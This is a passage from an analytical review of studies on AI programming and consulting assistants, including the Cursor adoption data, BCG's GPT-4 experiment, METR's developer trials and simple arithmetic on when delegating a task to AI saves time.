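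On average, adopting projects added about 29% more lines of code than they would have without Cursor. Nearly all of the gain came at the start. In the first month, new lines rose three- to fivefold, and the number of separate changes programmers saved rose by 55%. After two months, there was no significant gain in either.

The drawbacks lasted longer. He and colleagues used a program that scans code for likely faults, and found that its warnings rose by 30%. Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%, although the paper's discussion section gives 25%. Both measures are project totals, so they rise as a project grows. When He and colleagues compared projects that had grown similarly, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the increase therefore came from projects having more code.

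He and colleagues propose that the extra complexity later slowed the projects down. Programmers call this technical debt, the later work that a quick solution creates. Across all the projects, those that became more complex added fewer lines the following month, but the effect is too weak to explain why the gain disappeared. By their estimates, complexity would have had to rise by roughly 300%, or warnings by roughly 500%, to cancel out the benefit of Cursor.

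They therefore suspect that many developers tried Cursor on tasks that suited it, became frustrated with harder ones and stopped using it. They can't confirm this directly from the data, because the instruction file usually stays in a project after developers stop using Cursor. But in months when developers were still editing that file, the projects kept a speed gain.

This seems to support the claim that people who persist with AI get more out of it, since developers who kept refining their instructions may have learned to use the agent better. But it could also be a selection effect, and developers are more likely to edit their instructions in months when they are already doing a lot of work.

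Timing could also explain part of the early jump. A developer about to build a large feature has a good reason to install Cursor that week, and would have added many lines of code without it. Matching projects on their past activity can't remove this problem, because that activity doesn't show what developers were planning to build.

The factories had losses before they had gains, whereas these projects gained at first and then lost their advantage. The difference may be partly due to what each measure leaves out. The chair workshop's figures leave out an investment, which makes the early months look worse than they are. A count of new lines of code doesn't include the work of maintaining them, so a software project's early months look better than they are. The factory data also cover many years, while He and colleagues estimated effects for only six months after adoption. If the projects'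 developers got better at using agents after a year, the study would not show it.

### What individual developers report and do

Half of the Cursor projects had three or fewer contributors, but a project's output still depends on who joins and leaves. Two 2026 studies follow individual developers over time.

Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of records from programming software made by JetBrains, starting in October 2022. They compared 400 people who used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024 with 400 who never used it. Each month, the AI users typed 587 more characters than the month before, compared with 75 more for the others, and made 102 more deletions, compared with about 8 more.

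For every 100 additional characters, the AI users made about 17 additional deletions and the others about 10. The AI users also switched back to the programming software from other windows more often as time went on, while the others did so less often. In a separate survey of 62 developers who used AI, 82% said it had made them more productive, but half had noticed no change in how often they edited their own code.

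More typing doesn't necessarily mean more finished work, and the study can't show a J-curve even if one exists. Sergeyuk and colleagues fitted one straight line to each group's two years of data, so a dip wouldn't appear. The line also covers months before people had the assistant. The AI group includes only users who were still active in 2024, so it leaves out anyone who tried the assistant and gave it up that spring.

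Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Ninety-five people who used AI answered both times. By the second survey, 82% of respondents said that AI had reduced the time they spent writing code. Between the two surveys, their work shifted modestly from designing and writing towards reviewing, testing and debugging, though no single activity changed significantly.

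Vella and Blincoe use the term "supervisory engineering work" for the new part of the job, which is directing the AI and evaluating and correcting its output. This is close to using delegation judgement every day. The engineers felt more productive at both times, but their concentration and mental effort got worse. The share who named maintainability, the ease of changing code later, as their main concern about AI rose from 3% to 19%. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the engineers had reason to worry.

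These changes could have causes other than six months of experience. Over the same period, 82% of the engineers changed which AI tools they used, and the average number of tools rose from 1.9 to 2.9. They might have spent more time checking because they had learned that AI makes mistakes, or because newer tools gave them more code to check.

Individual developers look more like the Cursor projects than the factories. They report a benefit early, and the work of checking and correcting grows alongside it. Neither study timed people on comparable tasks as they gained experience, so neither can show whether anyone got better at using AI. Trials that time individual tasks come closer to showing this.

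AI can also help individual workers without raising their employer's profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Eighty per cent said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That 37% is about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations now use AI on a large scale. The share might be flat because firms that have just adopted AI are still in the initial dip and offset the gains of those that started earlier, or because the time employees save doesn't lead to higher sales or lower costs.

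## How workers judge what to hand over: an experiment with consultants

People can lose the time AI saves them if they also hand it tasks it does badly. Dozens of consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) made this mistake in a 2023 experiment. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) describes the boundary between what AI does well and badly as jagged, because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The first results came out in September 2023, and a journal published the final version in 2026. The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, so the experiment is better evidence about how people judge AI than about what AI can do now.

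### A new shoe and a choice of brand

The 758 participants were about 7% of BCG's consultants who do not manage others. Everyone first did a task without AI so that the researchers could measure each person's ability. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to one of three groups. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and the third used GPT-4 after a short overview of prompting (writing instructions for an AI model), with videos and documents that showed useful techniques. To encourage effort, BCG praised the best 20% to their supervisors and denied the worst 5% a recognition that counts towards the annual bonus.

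About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They had 18 small tasks, such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into groups of buyers and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well from simple instructions.

The other half advised an invented company on which of its brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers adapted the case from ones BCG uses in job interviews, and tested it until they had a version that good consultants could solve but GPT-4 got wrong unless it was given a lot of guidance.

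| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average grade, 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of jobs completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last job | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: how convincing the argument was, 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

AI made the consultants faster and their work better on the shoe tasks, though the size of the gain in quality depended on who judged the work and how. Business students graded answers written with AI about 30% higher than those written without it, and the gain was slightly larger when design students who knew the shoe trade did the grading. When design students rated individual shoe ideas for creativity alone, the gain was only 12 to 14%.

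Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the first task improved more with AI than those in the top half. Part of that difference would probably have appeared without AI, because some people do badly on one task through bad luck and better on the next.

On the brand task, the two AI groups combined were right 19 percentage points less often than the consultants without AI. They also finished sooner.

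### Why the consultants accepted a wrong answer

Consultants had no obvious sign that the brand task was unsuitable for AI. They regularly do this kind of analysis, and the researchers had designed the task to be about as complex as the shoe tasks. GPT-4 gave a plausible answer with reasons. To find the mistake in it, a consultant had to go back to the interviews and work out what they implied for the figures, which was most of the work that AI was supposed to save.

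A manager reading the recommendations might have missed the mistake too. Graders who didn't know the correct brand rated how clear and persuasive each argument was. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored about one and a half points higher than those without it. Good writing is often a sign that someone has thought carefully about a problem, but people can now get it from AI without doing that thinking.

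Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied on GPT-4 too much. That is the natural interpretation, but the experiment did not directly test whether people can tell which tasks are suitable for AI. Each consultant saw only one kind of task, and the researchers did not ask them to predict where AI would help, whereas METR did ask programmers this in its trials. Nearly 98% of the consultants with access to AI used it at least once, but the setting encouraged them to, and some might not have used it in their normal work.

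The loss of 19 points comes from a single task that the researchers built to mislead. It shows that skilled people can do worse with AI on familiar work, but not how often this happens.

The overview slightly improved people's grades on the shoe jobs, by more than chance would easily explain. On the brand task, people who saw it were right about 11 percentage points less often than people who had GPT-4 alone. Chance could have produced a gap of that size, so the evidence that the overview did harm is weak. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a benefit of more than a point or two.

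One explanation is that people who had just learned how to get good answers from GPT-4 trusted it more and checked it less. They did spend nearly five minutes less on the brand task than the other AI users. If that explanation is right, the overview taught them to write better requests, which is one part of tool skill, but didn't improve their delegation judgement. Longer training with practice and feedback might do better.

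Consulting experience helped with the brand task. Across all three groups, people in their first year at BCG were about 12 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to choose the right brand, although they did as well on the shoe tasks. The published results don't compare how badly GPT-4 misled frequent and occasional users of ChatGPT. The consultants also couldn't learn when to trust GPT-4 during the experiment, because they had no series of similar tasks in which to discover its mistakes. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that people need judgement about what to delegate, but no evidence that they acquire it through practice.

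### When handing over a task saves time

Simple arithmetic shows what a person has to judge. Let H be the time a task takes by hand, B the time to brief the AI and C the time to check its work. Let p be the chance that the AI succeeds. If it fails, the person notices and does the whole task by hand. Delegation then saves time on average if

B + C + (1 − p)H < H

which is the same as

p > (B + C)/H

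For a task that takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes to brief and check, p must be above 15/60, or 0.25. For a ten-minute task that takes 8 minutes to brief and check, p must be above 0.8.

So delegating can be worthwhile even when the AI usually fails, and can waste time even when it usually succeeds. If p is 0.4, delegating the hour-long task takes 15 minutes plus an average of 36 minutes redoing it, which saves 9 minutes. If p is 0.7, delegating the ten-minute task takes 8 minutes plus an average of 3 minutes redoing it, which loses a minute. Someone who remembers only how often the AI succeeded would choose wrongly in both cases.

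But longer tasks aren't always better to delegate, because they usually need a longer briefing and more checking, and AI fails at them more often. The formula also underestimates the benefit of delegating when a failed attempt is half right and the person can finish it quickly.

### Mistakes that get past the check

The brand task breaks the assumption that people notice every failure. Let m be the chance that the AI's work is wrong and the person accepts it, and let L be the time it later takes to deal with the consequences. The person now redoes the task only when they catch a failure, which happens with probability 1 − p − m. The average time is

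B + C + (1 − p − m)H + mL

In the earlier example of an hour's task, with 15 minutes of briefing and checking and a p of 0.7, delegation takes 33 minutes on average and saves 27 if the person catches every failure. If one result in twenty is wrong and gets past the check, the person appears to save 30 minutes per task, because they don't redo the work they wrongly accept. But if each of those mistakes takes ten hours to put right, there is no saving on average. If each takes twenty hours, delegation loses 30 minutes per task on average.

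More checking can then be worth the time. Suppose another ten minutes of checking reduces the missed mistakes from one in twenty to one in a hundred. If a missed mistake wastes twenty hours, delegating the task then saves almost six minutes instead of losing 30. The person has to know, or guess, how much time a mistake would waste before deciding how carefully to check.

About 15% of the consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, so only mistakes beyond that rate count against AI. Consultants who used GPT-4 without the overview saved nearly 7 minutes but were 14 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong brand. On average, they save no time if a wrong choice loses more than about 49 minutes. Consultants who also had the overview saved more time but made more mistakes, which puts their limit at about 47 minutes. A company that invests in the wrong brand will lose far more than that.

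### What practice can improve

Practice can reduce B, because someone who has delegated several similar tasks knows what to tell the AI and can reuse earlier instructions. It can also reduce C. The choir's treasurer once found that a program skipped members with blank due dates, so next time she can check for them first. She will also miss fewer mistakes, which lowers m. Clearer instructions and smaller steps raise p, but so does a better model.

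The harm from a mistake depends mostly on the work, but experienced users can reduce it by keeping backups or testing a change on a copy. The time a task takes by hand depends on underlying skill, and using AI doesn't shorten that time.

Practice also teaches people the success rate, p, but slowly. Suppose someone delegates 20 tasks of the same kind and 12 succeed. The true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. That is enough to justify delegating the hour-long task, since even 40% is well above the 25% required. For the ten-minute task, delegation probably isn't worthwhile, but some doubt remains. To know the rate to within about ten points, the person would need nearly a hundred attempts, and few people do that many tasks of one kind before the model changes.

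This learning requires feedback. A programmer whose code fails a test finds out within seconds, but a consultant who recommends the wrong brand may find out years later or never. The consultant could become more confident with every recommendation while learning nothing about p.

### Knowing when one's own answer is better

A person deciding whether to delegate also has to know how well they would do the task themselves. Andreas Fügener, Jörn Grahl, Alok Gupta and Wolfgang Ketter examined this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022). In their experiments, people and an AI classified images, and the AI was better on average. When the AI chose which images to pass to people, the two together did better than the AI alone, but people did not benefit when they chose which images to pass to the AI.

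People seemed to appreciate the AI's help, so distrust did not explain the poor results. They sensibly tried to keep the images they could classify themselves, but they often didn't know which ones those were.

An invented example shows how much it matters to judge well which tasks to delegate. Suppose an AI classifies 75% of images correctly, whether they are easy or hard. A person classifies 90% of the easy half correctly and 40% of the hard half. If she keeps the easy images and delegates the hard ones, the pair get 82.5% right, which is better than either alone. If she can't tell easy from hard and delegates half the images at random, they get 70% right, which is worse than the 75% they would get if she delegated everything.

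Classifying images is a much narrower task than consulting or programming, and office workers can discuss a case with a colleague. Still, the experiments indicate that workers need to know how good they are at a task to judge whether to delegate it, and a guide to an AI product can't supply that knowledge. If one person is better at a task than another, the two may be right to make different choices even with the same tool.

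### Reasons to keep a task that AI could do

People consider more than time savings when they choose what to delegate. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, studied product managers at Microsoft, who decide what a software product should do and coordinate the people who build it. They surveyed 885 product managers and interviewed 15 between April and June 2025. Among those who did not manage other people, 62% said they used generative AI daily or almost daily.

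Ulloa and colleagues distinguish delegation, the decision to hand over a task, from the use of AI that follows. They sort the influences on that decision into three kinds: identity (whether the managers see a task as part of their profession), accountability (how responsible they feel for the result), and personal and social influences, such as how delegation makes them feel and whether their team looks down on it. Each kind can come from the individual, the team or the whole organisation, so a manager who is happy to delegate a task may keep it because colleagues expect a person to do it.

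Accountability fits the arithmetic, since someone who must answer for a mistake should put a high value on L, but identity does not fit. A product manager might write a product plan herself because writing it is how she works out what she thinks, even if AI could produce an acceptable plan in a minute. Someone who measured only time would conclude that she had failed to learn the tool.

The study is about how people explain their choices, and it doesn't establish whether those choices were good. Only 17% of the managers who received the survey answered it, and they work for a company that makes AI tools and encourages its staff to use them. Many said they had started using AI by exploring it themselves, which is compatible with learning through practice but doesn't show whether they improved.

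### How supervision limits the use of AI

Briefing and checking take time that a person could spend on other work. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, build a model of AI adoption on this fact. A worker has a fixed amount of time and divides it between doing tasks and supervising AI. For a tool that does one kind of task, let χ be the amount of work it produces per hour of supervision, and g the hours the worker needs to produce one unit of the same work by hand. The tool can help only if

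χg > 1

Suppose a programmer needs half an hour to write a page of documentation, and AI produces six pages for each hour she supervises it. Then χg is 6 × 0.5 = 3, so each hour she spends supervising replaces three hours of writing. The earlier condition that p must exceed (B + C)/H is the same test for a single job.

Passing the test doesn't always make the AI worth using. If the programmer's employer values a page of documentation at 5 and an hour of her programming at 40, an hour spent supervising the AI produces six pages worth 30. She should keep programming, even though the AI writes documentation three times as fast as she does. If it produced nine pages an hour, worth 45, it would be worth using. But each further page is worth less as documentation accumulates, so she may use the AI for only part of the day. In the model, such partial use can be the best choice indefinitely, so a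 person who uses AI for two hours a day isn't necessarily still learning to use it for eight.

The model also implies that near the point where a tool becomes worth using, a small improvement makes it useful for many more kinds of task. A sudden increase in someone's use of AI may therefore look like a breakthrough in skill when the tool has only improved slightly. Koren and colleagues treat χ as a property of the tool, but a worker who learned to brief and check faster would also raise it. You therefore can't tell from an increase in use whether the tool or the worker improved.

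OpenAI's researchers are an extreme example of how little time people can have to supervise each task they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 each researcher ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. A researcher who spent all eight hours supervising would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. Nobody can check everything an agent does at that rate, so researchers have to decide which results to examine closely. The running time measures how much they delegate, but not how much of the work was useful.

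### How quickly a good judgement becomes a bad one

Judgements about p depend on the model, so the consultants' experience with GPT-4 would be a poor guide to today's models. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

Delegating a three-hour research task that needs an hour of briefing and checking saves time on average only if the assistant succeeds more than one time in three. At the March success rate of 23%, delegating would lose about 19 minutes on average, and at the October rate of 46% it would save about 23. A researcher who carefully measured the success rate in March would have been right to rule out such tasks, but that decision would have been wrong by October.

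Workers also need to know the success rate for each kind of task, not just the average. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in 25% when they wrote code for running finished models. If a task of each kind took three hours by hand and delegating it required an hour of briefing and checking, a researcher should delegate the monitoring and write the code by hand. Both jobs are technical work at the same company, so an outsider would have little reason to expect such different results.

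These differences also show how much the choice of tasks can affect the average success rate. If researchers assigned only these two kinds of work and the share of monitoring rose from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% with no change in the model. So OpenAI had good reason to caution that a change in assignments could explain part of its agents' improvement.

The formula treats every unaided failure as work a person has to redo, which makes delegation look worse than it is. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in an earlier OpenAI report needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who can fix a failing task with a two-minute correction should delegate more than the unaided success rate alone would justify. People might also learn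 with practice when to step in, but the success rates don't measure that skill.

Published test results are a poor substitute for trying a model on one's own work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates that forecasts based on METR's tests put the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time at 33 times what OpenAI found in its own research. The two figures measure different things, because METR's tasks are tidier than real assignments. But a worker deciding what to delegate needs to know the success rate on assignments like their own, and has to keep retrying tasks that failed before to notice when that rate changes.

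## Whether practice explains who gets faster: METR's trials with programmers

People who try AI on their own work can still misjudge how much it helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised controlled trial by METR in which 16 programmers took longer with AI than without it, but afterwards believed it had saved them time. Some readers concluded that AI does not help experts, and others that these programmers had not yet learned to use it.

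### A trial on real tasks

The programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each project had about 1.1 million lines of code and strict standards for new code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each one. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours.

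The programmers defined each task before the coin toss, so AI couldn't make them look more productive just by producing more code, as it could with the line counts from the Cursor projects.

When METR allowed AI, the programmers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming at the time. METR paid them $150 an hour for work on the tasks, with or without AI.

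Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. The programmers expected it to take 76 minutes with AI, but it took 119. After the trial they estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%, which would have meant 80 minutes. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting 61 minutes on average and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 62.

The programmers reported their own working times, but self-reporting doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the reported times.

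### How certain the slowdown is

METR's trial had only sixteen people, and its 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the 19% slowdown exactly from METR's public data, but when he used a method suited to small groups, the interval just included zero. He also found that AI added 24% to the total hours, compared with 19% to the typical task, because times with AI were more spread out and very long times count for more in a total.

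*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows such programmers down. The analysis allows for AI's effect to vary between groups as much as effects vary between trials in medicine and economics. If it varies that much, a repeat of the trial could plausibly find that AI does anything from cutting the time taken by 55% to almost tripling it.

AI may also have helped on most tasks despite the average slowdown. Lijo calculates that the share it helped on could be as low as 3% or as high as 82%. The range is wide because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Suppose two tasks take 70 and 130 minutes with AI, and two similar ones take 60 and 80 minutes without it. If the 70-minute task would have taken 80 minutes without AI, AI helped with it. If it would have taken 60, AI helped with neither task.

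### Why AI slowed these programmers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the models lacked the unwritten knowledge that the programmers relied on. The AI's code was often unusable, and the programmers expected too much of the AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help. The trial was too small to test each cause separately, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them.

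Within the trial, AI slowed programmers down more on the kinds of task they had done before. One programmer who was using a programming feature for the first time thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that an agent could not do better than the person who maintains a very specialised part of the code.

Such an expert can do the task quickly by hand, so delegating it can save less time. Briefing the AI also takes longer, because the expert has to explain things they normally just know. One programmer gave the example of a line of code that looked unnecessary but had to stay because older data depended on it.

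The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the pieces of code that Cursor generated. At that rate, asking for a piece of code loses time on average if briefing the AI and checking its code take more than 44% of the time needed to write it by hand. The actual break-even point is lower, because this calculation assumes that accepted code needs no further work. All the programmers said they had to modify the AI's code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

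The screen recordings show that, on tasks with AI allowed, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and they were idle slightly more often than when they worked without AI.

The programmers were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, so it's odd that they lost time at all. They may not have noticed the slowdown, or some may have accepted slower work because it was easier. One programmer said that tasks took less effort with AI, though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% continued to use Cursor.

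People can like a tool that saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Eighty-six per cent were satisfied with it, although around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

METR's programmers had a slow start with AI, but they thought it was already helping them, and most kept using it. This complicates the claim that a slow start makes people give up before the gains arrive.

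### What the first 50 hours showed

Before the trial, 93% of the programmers had used chat assistants such as ChatGPT, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave everyone live training in how to ask Cursor for changes, accept them and undo them, and gave them feedback during the trial. The researchers thought the programmers used Cursor about as well as the researchers themselves did.

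Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed programmers who had used Cursor before by about as much as those who hadn't. If inexperience with Cursor had caused the slowdown, the more experienced users should have lost less time. To check whether people improved during the trial, the researchers also left each person's first few tasks with AI out of the analysis. The slowdown hardly changed, even without the first eight.

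That check could miss much of the learning. The average programmer did only eight or nine tasks with AI, so leaving out eight removes most of the data. Lijo calculates that even with all 246 tasks, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. In the worked example of the power law, the time per task falls by about half between the first attempt and the eighth, which METR would probably have noticed. At the slower rate of learning, where each doubling of practice cuts the time by 10%, the time falls by 27% over the same eight tasks, which would be easy to miss.

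The most disputed evidence comes from grouping tasks by how many hours the programmer had already used Cursor. Programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours. The only programmer with more than 50 hours of experience took about 25% less time with AI. Becker and colleagues wrote that Cursor might therefore have a high skill ceiling, so that people with a lot of experience get faster.

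After the paper appeared online, another programmer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this person down. When both people are counted among those with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, that group's time saving falls from about 25% to about zero. Becker and colleagues explain this in a footnote but did not change the chart, so a reader who looks only at the chart will still see a large gain.

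The original 25% was weak evidence anyway. Times varied so much in METR's data that a programmer with the average number of tasks who seems to save 25% could plausibly be saving 60% or losing 40%. A selection effect is also possible, since people whom Cursor suits are more likely to keep using it.

### The argument about the learning curve

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, suggested that the trial had tested people who were still early in learning to use the tools. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, he pointed out that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. He thought that fitting it into their established way of working had slowed them down while they learned. A quarter of the participants did get faster, and one of the best results came from the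 person who seemed to have the most experience with Cursor.

Nate Rush, who ran the trial with Becker, replied that some earlier trials had found gains among programmers who had similar or less experience with their tools. Inexperience therefore can't easily explain why METR's result differed. Rush added that most of the programmers already used the editor Cursor is based on, and that people generally considered Cursor easy to pick up. The outside experts also knew how much experience the participants had, and still predicted large time savings.

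Rush's most interesting objection was that long experience with AI could make it look more useful by leaving programmers worse at working without it. Suppose a programmer takes 100 minutes over a task both with AI and without it. After a year of relying on AI, they still take 100 minutes with it, but they are out of practice and now need 125 minutes without it. A trial would find that AI saves 20% of their time, although they have become no better at using it. To measure skill with AI, a study would have to check whether times with AI had fallen, not only whether the gap between times with and without it had widened.

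But Rush agreed that people might pick up some skills only after hundreds of hours, and said the trial provided little evidence about them. Willison accepted that a single cause was unlikely to explain the result. The factor that stood out most to him was how well the programmers knew their projects.

With the corrected figure, the trial gives Willison's theory almost no support but doesn't refute it. Fifty hours is more than a working week, so the lack of a clear trend is some evidence against large, quick gains from practice with the tools of early 2025. Two people are far too few to show what happens after fifty hours.

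### The follow-up trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 and reported results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the programmers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. By then, more open-source programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
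|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, 10 returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, 47 new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both results from the follow-up are consistent with AI having made no difference. But METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the data. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse.

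Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. If she holds back those three, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, although AI saves her 31% overall.

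Some participants left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If people gave up on the hardest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. Agents also made time harder to record, because people worked on something else while an agent was running. Some participants said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. METR concluded that the data were "only very weak evidence" of how much AI's effect had improved since the first trial.

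### Whether programmers know where AI helps

METR's argument about missing tasks depends on programmers being able to tell which tasks AI will help with. They may not be able to, since participants in the first trial badly misjudged AI's average effect.

A reanalysis of the follow-up data offers some support for the assumption. AI reduced the time by about 6% across all tasks, by about 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted it would save them at least an hour, and by about 5% on the rest. They made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI.

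So the programmers may be able to judge where AI will help more, which is part of knowing what to delegate, even if they can't judge how much time it will save. But the gap between 5% and 12% is small, and the reanalysis doesn't include an estimate of its uncertainty. The analyst also tried different dividing lines and chose one because it gave a large gap. And AI can save an hour only on a task that takes more than an hour by hand, so the result might partly reflect the length of the tasks rather than the programmers' judgement.

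The reanalysis also considered a scenario in which half the people and tasks were missing from METR's data and AI helped them about as much as it did in the best cases recorded. Including them raises the estimated time saving from 6% to about 20%. This shows how much missing tasks could matter, but nobody knows how much time AI saved on tasks that programmers never submitted.

Even if programmers have this judgement, the data don't show how they got it. They might have learned it by using AI, or they might simply know which of their tasks are tedious or unfamiliar. To tell which, METR would need to test whether the same people's predictions became more accurate as they gained experience.

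### Better models or more practice

Practice may not explain the change from 19% slower to 18% faster, even though the change looks like a J-curve. The 19% is an average for all 16 original programmers, and only ten came back. Programmers who disliked working without AI had a reason to stay away, and so perhaps did those who had no interest in AI. The returning programmers also had better models, different tools and different tasks. They had probably had more practice as well, but the trial can't separate its effect from the effects of these other differences.

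Comparing returning programmers with new ones doesn't solve the problem. The new ones may have used AI just as much elsewhere, and they worked on different kinds of projects. Chance could also easily produce a gap as large as the one between 18% and 4%.

A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), suggests how much the model alone can matter. Researchers randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because the assignment was random, differences in the users' experience are unlikely to explain the gap.

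At the returning programmers' measured speed, a task that takes 100 minutes by hand would take 82 minutes with AI, compared with 119 in the first trial, a speedup of about 1.45 times. The pilot covers only one task and two later models, so it doesn't show what caused the speedup. But it makes it plausible that better models could have produced all of the speedup without any learning by the programmers.

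The same design could measure the effect of practice if all the programmers used the same model and some, chosen at random, had first spent, say, 100 hours with it, but neither of METR's trials did this.

### Reports of working three times as fast

METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers produced much larger numbers than either trial. The respondents, who included software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, answered between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

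On one of these questions, the median respondent put the increase at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. People with more experience of AI tools also reported larger gains. This would fit with people improving through practice, but people who benefit from AI are also more likely to keep using it, and those who have spent a long time learning a tool may be more willing to believe it was worthwhile. The models also improved between March 2025 and March 2026.

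People can be right about their speed and still mislead others about how much AI helps. METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026) explains why with the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Before AI, a document took her one hour and a code change took five. With AI, each takes one hour. She still spends four hours a day on each kind of work, but now finishes four code changes a day instead of 0.8.

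The work she now does in a day would have taken her 24 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report working three times as fast. But her old day's work would still take 4.8 hours, so she is only 1.67 times as fast on the tasks she used to do. METR calculates that the value of her work has increased about 2.2 times, if documents and code changes matter equally to her and each additional one is worth less to her. The gap between these measures is widest when people take on work they would never have bothered with before AI made it quick.

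METR gives several reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as respondents say. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller increases in value than any other group. They might have been more realistic, or the trial might have made them too cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer.

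METR also looked closely at seven people who said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR is also cautious about its own estimates from records of AI use. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats time savings of 1.5 to 13 times as a soft upper limit.

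*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies on AI programming assistants, found the same difference between opinion and measurement. Positive results were most common when researchers asked people about their productivity, while studies that measured it more often found no effect or a loss.

AI may still have saved the respondents time. METR considers their average answers plausible, and the models of 2026 are much better than those in the first trial. But people who lost time in 2025 thought they had saved 20%, so the 2026 answers can't establish how much of the reported gain is real, let alone how much came from practice.

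### Why people can't easily tell whether they are improving

Participants in the first trial predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, both with AI and without it, and they recorded how long every task took. Yet after around 20 hours of work on tasks with AI allowed, they had only lowered their estimate of its benefit from 24% to 20%.

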